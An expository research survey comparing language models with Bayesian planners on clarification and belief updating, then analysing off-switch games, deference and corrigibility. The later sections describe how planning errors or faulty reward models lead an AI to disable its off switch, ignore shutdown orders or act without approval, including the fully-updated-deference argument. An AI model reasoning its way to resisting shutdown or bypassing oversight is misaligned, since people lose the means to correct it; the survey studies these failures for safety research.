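A language model produces text one token at a time and is not a POMDP solver. Nothing in its design requires it to store a probability for each goal or calculate the value of an answer. Comparing it with an explicit Bayesian planner can show how much worse it does with the same information, and sometimes which ability it lacks. But even if the model makes the same mistakes as a planner that uses QMDP or another approximation, the comparison doesn't show that the model uses that approximation.

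*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in a task where the exact belief is easy to compute. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user chose. Each of the 624 simulated users has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The exact Bayesian assistant predicted the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 70B, the best language model in the test, went from 45% to 58%. Two of the smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did not improve. Human participants went from 39% to 47%.

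Qiu and colleagues' training experiment is still informative, though its models are now old. They trained copies of three small models either on the user's true choices or on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. Gemma 2 9B reached 61% accuracy after training on the true choices and 76% after training on the guesses, and the other two models also did better with the guesses. The researchers had expected that imitating the guesses would teach a model to maintain uncertainty. A model trained on true choices has to imitate an assistant that is right even when the evidence is not enough to determine the answer.

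Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used linear classifiers called probes to read an estimate of the user's preferences from the internal activity of each of these trained models. They then gave that estimate to the explicit Bayesian assistant to see what it would recommend. The model trained on Bayesian guesses chose about as well as its estimated beliefs allowed. The model trained on true choices did not use all the information in its beliefs when making recommendations. Transferring beliefs from the first model to the second made the second more accurate, but not as accurate as the first. Training on the Bayesian guesses therefore produced both better beliefs and better use of them.

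Both models put more probability on their preferred flight than the Bayesian assistant did. This does not by itself show overconfidence about the user, because an exact planner always picks its best option, however uncertain it is about the goal. The flight task also gives the models no chance to ask questions, so it tests how they update beliefs but not whether they seek information.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice between asking and acting in a game called *Collaborative Battleship*. A captain can either fire at a hidden board or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the board. The hidden state is a set of ships and not a person's goal, but the decision is similar. Llama 4 Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. GPT-5 played at least as well as the average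 human.

Grand and colleagues then gave the weaker models a set of weighted particles to represent possible boards. The language model suggested questions, and the program chose the most informative one and asked it only if the answer would raise the chance of a hit on the next turn enough to justify the delay. With this help, Llama 4 Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against humans and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. The model could already suggest useful questions but needed an explicit belief about the board to choose among them.

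### Whether language models ask

A goal expressed in natural language has no fixed list of possibilities, so no exact planner is available for comparison. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses an approximate planner, REVOIR, which simulates the user's answers under several hypotheses. It asks a question only if the expected improvement in its final answer outweighs the effort required of the user. It looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a series of questions that help only in combination.

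On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR with the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.537 for correctness and asked 1.9 questions on average. When the same model decided for itself when to ask, it scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. A version of REVOIR that optimized for certainty rather than better answers asked up to nine questions and scored no higher. GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, asked very few questions when it decided for itself, and its answers were less correct than REVOIR's. With more time to reason, it asked even fewer, apparently because it used the time to improve its answer to one interpretation of the question.

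In simulated household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even a model that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR, so asking more questions does not ensure that an assistant uses the answers well.

Some models answered for several interpretations without asking which one the user meant. When a user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film, while GPT-5.4 mini named only the actor from the 1947 film. On this test, Gemini's long direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. However, the scoring did not penalise length, and an assistant that has to book a flight or delete a file cannot act on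 every interpretation.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He et al., 2026) measures when language models stop asking questions and commit. It describes the problem as a POMDP but does not compare the models with a POMDP planner. A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and reveals more in conversation. After each turn, the model ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation. When the 14 models committed, they ranked the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computer tasks, compared with 7% for random guessing. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible.

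GPT-5.4 committed after about one or two turns, with accuracy between 13% and 25%. Qwen3.5 9B took six to nine turns but was hardly more accurate, at 16% to 25%. In about half of its shopping conversations, Qwen3.5 9B ended up confident in the wrong product. Reinforcement learning made it less overconfident, reducing that share from 53% to 19%, but its accuracy at finding the right product rose only from 15% to 24%. "Confident" here means below the median uncertainty across all the conversations, so these shares do not directly measure calibration.

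In a small shopping study with less vague requests, people acting as the assistant found the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the median model and 37% for the best. With only 50 human sessions, people's lead over the best model could be chance. When the models read the conversations people had conducted, their median accuracy rose to 49.5%. They could infer what the user wanted from good questions and answers, but they did not ask good enough questions themselves.

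Models may also fail to ask for clarification when the probabilities they report show that they are uncertain. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which of 24 pieces to place. When a model chose a piece, it gave the text naming that piece an average probability of 0.97, but only 53% of the choices were right. When the researchers separately asked for a probability for each piece, the answers were better calibrated and became more spread out as instructions became vaguer. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%, and the models acted without asking on most of the turns where they were least certain.

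Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed their stated uncertainty, so an explicit planner that used their stated beliefs would also have asked too rarely in such cases.

### Recovering from an early guess

An early guess does less harm if the assistant can correct it later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks whose instructions arrived over several turns. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they got all the instructions at once. They often made assumptions early, attempted a complete solution too soon, and then relied on that attempt too heavily to recover.

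*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the test partly caused this result, because its simulated users did not correct wrong assumptions. A tentative answer can be a reasonable way to find out what someone wants if they will object to mistakes. The paper also reports that rewriting the user's input to clarify their intention recovered much of the lost performance. This suggests that the models could do the tasks but had trouble working out what the user meant from the conversation.

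People also act on ambiguous instructions without asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that in a block-building dialogue, human builders rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, while language models sometimes did. For example, when an instruction referred to "the previous one", a model gave the two possible meanings and asked which was right. Acting first is a mistake only if a question would have been worth its penalty, which depends partly on how easily the person can correct the result.

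REVOIR takes this into account. It asked fewer questions at every setting when users could correct its answers. At the most generous setting, the average fell from 5.6 questions to 2.6, plus 1.3 corrections from the user. The same language model deciding for itself asked slightly more questions when corrections were possible, 4.5 instead of 3.8.

Corrections help only if the person notices the mistake. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle and asked how they would respond. When participants saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell correct placements from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on the wrong turns, they accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones. The researchers had used the right answers to decide when to express doubt.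 When they used the model's own stated uncertainty instead, participants deferred to the warnings but did not make better decisions.

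## Effects on deference and shutdown

A person can prevent a mistake if the assistant proposes an action before taking it and lets them refuse. Deferring has the same benefit as asking a question, so an approximation that distorts the value of information can also affect whether people can stop the assistant or switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single proposal. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

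- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

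$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Let G = E[max(U, 0)] be the expected benefit from the cases where the action helps, and let L = E[max(−U, 0)] be the expected harm from the cases where it hurts. Acting at once is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth G. Deferring is therefore better than acting by L and better than switching off by G, so its gain over the better of these two alternatives is the smaller of L and G. This gain is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it hurting, even if it is almost sure which will happen.

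Suppose the two-goal assistant proposes to act for A, which earns 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. G is 7 and L is 6, so deferring is worth 7 and acting is worth 1, a gain of 6 from deferring. Learning the goal would be worth more, because the assistant could then act for B if B were the goal, whereas a refusal in this game ends the task.

The gain shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 10, the gain is 4.0 when the standard deviation is 20, 0.83 when it is 10, and 0.04 when it is 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. They also warn against exaggerating the robot's uncertainty. In a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy observation of what the human wants, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the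 correct Bayesian belief.

### Human error and the cost of asking

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever U is, and asking carries a penalty c. Deferring is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL − c, which is more than acting at once if

$$(1-\varepsilon)L > \varepsilon G + c$$

The left side is the harm the human would prevent, and the right side is the benefit the human would wrongly refuse, plus the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the two-goal assistant should defer if the user errs less than 38% of the time.

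A confident assistant tolerates far fewer user errors. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. It believes that U, the value of booking, is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant books without asking. A penalty above 0.5 for deferring has the same effect.

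Neth points out that such an assistant may still value information. If Alice errs 2% of the time, hearing her answer and being able to overrule it is worth 40, the same as booking at once, while being bound by her answer is worth slightly less. So the theorem that free information never hurts does not guarantee that an AI will obey the person who provides it.

Real people do not err at a constant rate. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of error. They show that the value of deferring depends on only five numbers: the probability p that the action is beneficial, the average utilities e₊ and e₋ of beneficial and harmful actions, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in each case. Without a penalty for asking, deferring is worth

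$$p\,r_{+}\,e_{+} + (1-p)(1-r_{-})\,e_{-}$$

An approximate belief that gets these five numbers right can lead to the right decision about deferring, even if it is inaccurate in many other ways.

### The gain under each approximation

The table shows what different planners calculate when the two-goal assistant can act for A, stop, defer at a penalty of 1, or wait one step without penalty. The user is rational and replies immediately, and the discount factor is 0.95.

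| Planner | Act for A | Defer | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 6 | 5.7 | Defer |
| QMDP | 1 | 6 | 6.65 | Wait |
| Point-based, one stored belief | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | Act |
| Particles that all represent goal A | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | Act |

QMDP calculates the value of deferring correctly, because here the human, who knows the goal, makes the later choice. An assistant that uses QMDP and can't wait therefore defers exactly when it should. If the assistant can wait, QMDP assumes that the assistant will know U one step later and earn γG. The assistant then prefers waiting to deferring whenever the penalty c is greater than (1 − γ)G, which is 0.35 in the example. An assistant that waits leaves its off switch alone, so the user loses its help but can still shut it down.

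The point-based planner fails if the assistant has to stop itself when the user refuses, because it then needs a plan for stopping. If it stores only the belief 0.7, it has no such plan, so it assigns deferring a penalty and no benefit. If the user objects anyway, the assistant carries on, even though its belief in A has fallen to zero. The remedies are the same as for questions, such as storing the beliefs that follow each answer.

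If the particle set has lost every goal with a negative U, the assistant calculates that the expected harm L is zero and that deferring gains nothing. Chance drift alone can cause this loss. Any penalty for asking then makes the assistant act. Without a penalty, acting and deferring are tied, and a designer could have the assistant defer in a tie. But this protection depends on a perfectly reliable user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for a robot certain of U only if the human is rational.

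A refusal doesn't restore the lost goals either. If the set has instead lost every goal with a positive U, the assistant switches itself off without proposing anything, which is the opposite fault.

Neth raises a different problem for an AI that knows its own reasoning is approximate. The theorem on the value of information assumes that the agent is certain to update its belief by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so a realistic AI can only approximate it. An AI that expects to mishandle an answer can rationally refuse to hear it. For example, if the two-goal assistant thought it had more than a 21% chance of doing the opposite of what an answer implied, it would prefer acting for A immediately to asking one free question. The standard planners calculate as if their later updates and choices will be correct, so the objection would apply instead to a more sophisticated AI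 that modelled its own mistakes.

### A rare harm

Suppose an action has a utility of 5 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting immediately is worth −5.05, switching off is worth 0, and deferring to a rational human is worth 4.95 − c, where c is the penalty for deferring. If c is 1, deferring is worth 3.95 and is the best choice. It would still be the best choice if the human chose wrongly up to a quarter of the time.

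A planner that draws 100 samples from this belief misses the harmful case 37% of the time. When it does, it values acting at 5 and deferring at 4, so it acts. This is an extreme case of the small-sample bias in tree search. Averaged over all possible samples, the planner's choices are worth about 0.66, over 80% less than deferring. If it faces ten such decisions and draws new samples each time, it is 99% likely to act at least once without asking.

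The stored belief may be correct throughout, so auditing it would not reveal the problem.

With 500 samples, the miss rate falls to 0.7%. But 500 samples would usually miss a harm that was ten times rarer and ten times worse, even though the expected harm would be the same. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) likewise describes rare events with large negative rewards as very challenging for sampling-based planners.

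### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling offers a way to find rare harms without drawing a huge number of samples. The planner deliberately samples dangerous cases more often than they occur, then gives each of them less weight. If p(s) is the true probability of case s and q(s) is the probability with which the planner samples it, the estimated value of a plan from K samples is

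$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,V(s_i)$$

Suppose the planner in the rare-harm example samples the harmful case half the time. Each harmful sample gets a weight of 0.02 (0.01 / 0.5) and each harmless one a weight of 1.98. If ten samples contain five of each, the estimated value of acting is exactly −5.05. Ten samples miss the harm about 0.1% of the time, compared with 90% under ordinary sampling.

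*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds this method to DESPOT, which plans on a fixed set of sampled scenarios. One of the paper's tests resembles the rare-harm example. A tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. Opening the door without the tiger earns 10, but opening the right door when the tiger is there loses 10,000. Listening has a penalty of 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time.

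With 500 scenarios, DESPOT scored −2.20, while the two versions with importance sampling scored 3.70 and 3.75. Both versions were close to optimal with only 32 scenarios. DESPOT probably fell short even with 500 because reassuring evidence makes the danger rare while it is still large enough to matter. After the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the probability that it is on the right falls to about 0.2%. Opening the right door is still a bad choice, but about 41% of the time, none of the 500 scenarios has the tiger there.

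Importance sampling also helped in a larger problem with about 10⁴⁹ possible states, in which a robot clears a minefield. The score improved from −11.1 to about −3.5, mainly because the robot hit fewer mines. Importance sampling made almost no difference on RockSample, which has no rare disasters.

The method depends on knowing which cases to sample more often. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a given plan, the best choice is to sample each state in proportion to its probability multiplied by

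$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v \mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v \mid s)}$$

where v is the total reward that the plan earns from state s. To estimate the value of acting in the rare-harm example, the planner should sample the harmful case 67% of the time. To estimate the value of deferring, it should do so only 0.25% of the time, less often than the harm actually occurs, because the human would prevent it.

This creates a difficulty for an assistant that usually behaves well. Luo and colleagues learn the sampling probabilities from 50,000 simulated runs of the original DESPOT, using hand-chosen features of the state. In the tiger problem, their method learned to sample the dangerous state 60% of the time because DESPOT had sometimes opened the wrong door in those runs. If the runs came from an assistant that always deferred, the harmful case would look unimportant, and the planner might miss it when judging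 whether to act alone. The training runs for an assistant should therefore include simulations in which it does not defer.

The method also can't find a harm that the model assigns zero probability. It doesn't help either if an earlier filter has already removed the harmful goal from the belief.

### An AI that expects to learn the rest

Even an exact planner has reason to defer to a human only while the human knows something useful that it doesn't. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that a capable AI could therefore prefer to learn what the human knows rather than let itself be shut down.

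The argument starts with an AI that has ruled out one utility function and considers two others equally likely. No outcome is good under both, so optimising their average will produce a mediocre result. If the AI shuts down, the humans will pursue what they actually want, which could be better even if they are less capable. In that case, the AI should accept shutdown. But Arbital adds another option: the AI could avoid shutdown, observe people to learn which utility function is right, and then optimise it. A sufficiently capable AI would expect this to achieve more than the humans could alone.

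Even before the AI finishes learning, it has a reason to avoid shutdown if it expects to learn enough later. Arbital argues that making the AI believe it can never learn the true utility function does not solve this problem, because deference requires human behaviour to depend on that function, and an AI can learn from any behaviour that does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

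Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this argument between Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, and the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell said that the AI would still let itself be switched off. He also argued that giving an AI a method for learning human values is real progress, just as having a square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he replied that if the method leads the AI to the wrong values, the AI will still extract the information it needs and then pursue those values without accepting shutdown.

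Much of the disagreement is about whether the AI would eventually learn the right goal. If it would, its resistance to shutdown might serve the person well. But if the true goal is not among the possibilities the AI considers, more evidence can only make it confident in a wrong one. Better planning would not correct this, because the error would be in the model.

The problem can appear earlier with an approximate planner such as QMDP, which always plans as if it were about to become fully updated. Suppose the two goals in the example are equally likely, and the user is about to switch the assistant off and do the task without it. The assistant can disable the switch at a penalty of 1, and the user would still answer its questions afterwards. An exact planner calculates an expected value of about 4.1 for disabling the switch and then asking questions, so it accepts shutdown if the user's own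 work would be worth more than that. QMDP calculates 8.5 for disabling the switch, so it accepts shutdown only if the user's work would be worth more than that.

If the user would stop answering after losing control of the switch, the exact planner's estimate for disabling it falls to −1, while the QMDP estimate remains 8.5. The QMDP assistant could then disable its switch, expecting to act on information that will never arrive, and wait forever. This is much worse than the harmless waiting in the one-proposal game, and the only difference is that the action that keeps the task open now also removes the user's control.

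A point-based planner that lacks plans for using answers makes the opposite error. It undervalues what it could learn after disabling the switch, so it has less reason to avoid shutdown in order to learn, but it is also more likely to act without asking. An assistant whose particles have all collapsed to goal A behaves as if it were fully updated, even if it has received no evidence about the goal. It expects 10 from acting immediately and will not accept shutdown for anything less.

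### Repeated tasks and costly answers

The off-switch game lasts for one decision, so a robot whose proposal has just been refused loses nothing by shutting down. Suppose instead that the two-goal assistant could help with the same task 100 times, with the same goal each time and no discounting. It proposes to act for A, and the user tells it to shut down. If the user is rational, the assistant can infer that the goal is B. Acting for B over the remaining 99 rounds is then worth 990, while shutting down is worth 0, so an exact planner ignores the instruction if it can.

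The problem arises partly because the user has only one instruction for both "not that" and "stop altogether". If the user can also reject a proposal without shutting the assistant down, a rational user with goal B will do that. The assistant can then infer from a shutdown instruction that nothing it could do would be worthwhile, so it has no reason to stay on.

That repair depends on the assistant trusting the instruction. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it can be useful, and it believes that a user who would benefit from its help shuts it down by mistake 1% of the time. After an instruction to shut down, it is still 91% sure that it can be useful, so it stays on unless the possible harm is about ten times the possible benefit. A planner that represents its belief with 500 samples makes this worse, because most sets of 500 samples leave out the 0.1% possibility that the assistant is useless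 or harmful. The planner then treats the instruction as certainly a mistake.

A penalty for answers weakens deference in a different way. An exact planner acts without approval whenever the harm that a reliable person could prevent is less than the penalty c. People may want this, since an assistant that sought approval for every trivial step would be useless. But the assistant then needs an accurate estimate of the expected harm L, which can depend mostly on rare cases that a sample is likely to miss. In the rare-harm example, the true L is 10, so the assistant should ask at any penalty below 4.95, above which switching off is better. If its sample misses the harm, it estimates L as zero, and even a tiny penalty makes it act without asking.

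### When the AI knows something the person does not

A perfectly rational human may also be the wrong one to make the decision if the AI has information the human lacks. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) illustrates this with an AI that has obtained code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI knows whether the code is legacy, written for version 1.0, or modern, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

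| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. In the best joint policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and defers on modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. Acting alone is better with legacy code because the AI privately knows that such code can do little damage.

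Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a similar game with three versions of the operating system. When the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the AI's best policy is to defer every time. When the human knows the full number, there is one type of code for which the AI should act without asking. The extra information makes a better combination of outcomes possible, but only if the AI defers less. Letting the AI share a limited amount of information with the human can also reduce deference. But if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is an optimal policy.

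Finding the best pair of policies in these games is NP-hard, and Garber and colleagues note that algorithms that miss the optimum may behave differently from their results. Such algorithms can produce more deference than the optimal policies or less. For example, an AI that always deferred in the first game would average 0.75 less payoff than the optimum but would remain easy to stop.

Sampling can cause the more dangerous error. Suppose the AI has modern code and samples two possible computers. There is a one-in-four chance that both samples run version 2.0, which makes running the code appear to be worth 5 whether or not the AI asks first. Any penalty for asking then leads the AI to run the code without asking. The true value of running it immediately is 0, while deferring is worth 2.5 minus the penalty. Because an AI with private information can be right to act alone, an observer could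 not tell just from seeing it bypass the human whether its planning was sound.

### Making deference a separate objective

All of these failures are possible because the AI defers only when it calculates that deferring is better. Some designs avoid this dependence. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the interaction between human and AI without relying on uncertainty about preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop with a utility that does not depend on the task.

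*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights on the first four are large enough that no task reward can outweigh them. In the rare-harm example, a sample that missed the harm would no longer matter, because the reward for deferring does not depend on the estimate of U.

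Nayebi also proves a bound that connects planning error directly to deference. For a single decision, the probability that the AI acts without waiting for the human, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

Here ε_plan is the expected utility that the planner loses compared with the best policy, ε_model is the largest error in the learned objectives, and the three Δs are safety margins set by the weights. If each margin is 60 and the objectives are exact, a planner that loses at most 1 unit of expected utility fails no more than 5% of the time. With an ordinary objective, a planner could lose the same amount and never ask about a rare disaster.

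This protection requires the AI to wait for approval of every action, so the person has to answer even when there is almost nothing to gain. The bound also does not extend well to long tasks. Nayebi's theorem for several rounds requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by its largest possible reward. At a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier is 38. But under Nayebi's definitions, the smallest margin is always less than a quarter of the sum, so the theorem can apply only if the discount factor is below one ninth. An AI with such a low discount factor would give almost no weight to anything more than a step or two ahead.

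## Telling planner error from a wrong model of the person

An assistant that acts without asking, or carries on after the person tells it to stop, may have planned badly, or it may have planned perfectly with a wrong model of the person. In the two-goal example, an exact planner with a false assumption about the person can reproduce each failure of an approximate planner.

| What the assistant does | Faulty planning, right model | Exact planning, wrong model |
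|---|---|---|
| Acts for A without asking | A point-based planner stores only the belief 0.7 | The assistant believes that answers are right half the time |
| Waits forever | QMDP assumes that one step will reveal the goal | The assistant believes that the user has a 90% chance of volunteering the goal at each step |
| Acts for A, expecting nearly 10 | The particle set has lost goal B | The assistant starts out 99% sure of A |
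| Carries on after a refusal | A point-based planner has no plan for stopping | The assistant's reward function contains a sign error |

A better planner fixes the faults in the middle column but not those in the right column, where the assistant already makes the best use of its model.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs small games in which planning is trivial and the fault lies in the reward function. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action either earns 2 or loses 50. The human recommends an action, and the robot updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, assuming the human recommends the best action more than 99% of the time.

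In one case in ten, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot expects the risky action to earn 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all games. Even with the best possible recommendations, the expected reward per game is about −1.05.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky path. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so no belief about θ would make it stop. In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it thinks its action might do harm, but this robot rules out harm.

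Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order helps, because the human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take another route to the same reward if that route avoids the button.

Carey considers two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes the error-free robot shut down too, so the game has no value. The second gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing from that point. This works if avoiding the shutdown button carries a small penalty, but fails if it brings a small gain.

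The faulty robot's belief about θ would pass a calibration check, because it stays at 50% and θ is 1 half the time. It stays there because the risky action is always best under the robot's reward function, so a recommendation of the safe action provides no evidence about θ. The error shows up in its predictions of the human. The robot gives the safe action less than a 0.5% chance of being recommended, but a human who always recommends the better action recommends the safe one in half of all games.

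Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same problems, and argues that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being correct. Such a module would also stop a robot that had planned badly, as long as the robot had no reason to avoid or disable it.

### Features the robot does not know about

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) removes planning from the problem almost entirely. In each of many rounds, a human orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action has ten numerical features, and the human's goal is a set of weights on those features. Since no round affects the next, the robot does best by taking the action with the highest reward under the mean of its belief about the weights.

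With a correct model, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better if the human sometimes makes mistakes, because it can learn from many orders and overrule a bad one.

In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it should have, and it could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. In the extreme case, a robot that knows only one feature concludes that the best action must have either the highest or the lowest value of that feature, so it treats an order for any of the other eight of the ten actions as a mistake. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but it still eventually outperformed a blindly obedient robot.

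An approximation can also protect against a wrong model. The simulated robots used maximum-likelihood estimation, choosing the weights that best explained the orders and ignoring the prior. If such a robot misjudges how often the human errs, all its estimated weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so its choices do not change. The exact Bayesian robot balances the orders against its prior, so the same misjudgement can change its choices.

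Milli and colleagues use another property of the maximum-likelihood robot to detect missing features. After a single order, it agrees with that order if any set of weights could justify it. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds and counts how many orders it would have agreed with, judging from each order alone. If it would often have disagreed, it probably lacks features, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this raised its reward when features were missing and made no difference otherwise.

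Carey describes a robot that would pass the test and still do harm. Suppose it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect. Once the trial period ends, it performs the bad one every time.

### A limit on what the person can show

A robot can have the right goals and rewards in its model and still misread how the person communicates. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a block-building game that starts with one block on top of another. The human wants either a short shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

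A literal robot assumes that the human builds as if alone, choosing at random between equally good placements. A human who wants the short shape must place her block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does so half the time. If the robot's prior for the short shape is b, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A prior of 0.25 on the short shape rises only to 0.4. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape instead of the short one the human wants. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot rules out the short shape and adds a block at the side, which also makes the tall one. Whenever the prior is below one third, she cannot get the short shape with either move. Assuming a more rational human would not help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.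 Deeper search would not help either, because the robot has only one move left and chooses it correctly given its belief.

A robot that expects to be taught escapes this limit. It first imagines a human who anticipates how a literal robot would respond, and then interprets the real human's action as coming from that imagined one. The imagined literal robot has to choose with some randomness. With a prior of 0.25 and a moderate amount of randomness, it follows a side block with another side block 40% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The imagined human's expected rewards are then:

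| Human's placement | Wants the short shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A block at the side now means "short" and a block on top means "tall". If the human reliably takes the better action, a single block makes the robot certain of her goal, however low a probability it had assigned to that goal before.

### When one step really does reveal the goal

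Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define a class of "action-separable" games in which this reasoning solves the whole game. At the current state and belief, two conditions must hold:

- Every goal has at least one best teaching action, and no action is best for two different goals.
- Teaching is free. If the robot responds well, the pair earns as much as it would have if the robot had known the goal from the start.

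The robot moves after the human, so it knows the goal by the time it acts. A QMDP-like assumption that one step resolves all uncertainty about the goal is then exact, and the resulting pair of policies is optimal. An algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

The conditions are demanding. There must be at least as many human actions as goals, which rules out the Minecraft-like building game. In the paperclip game, teaching sometimes requires the human to give up a little of her own reward to send the right signal.

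The guarantee also assumes that the human is close to perfectly rational. In the model, the odds that she takes the better of two actions are e^(βd), where d is the difference in expected reward and β measures her rationality. With a prior of 0.25, the robot builds the short shape after a side block if it assumes that β is above about 1.65. At that β, a human who wants the tall shape would still place a misleading block 28% of the time. With a prior of 0.01, the misleading block's expected reward for her is only 0.017 below that of the better action, and β has to be about 270. For priors below one third, the required β grows exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes less random.

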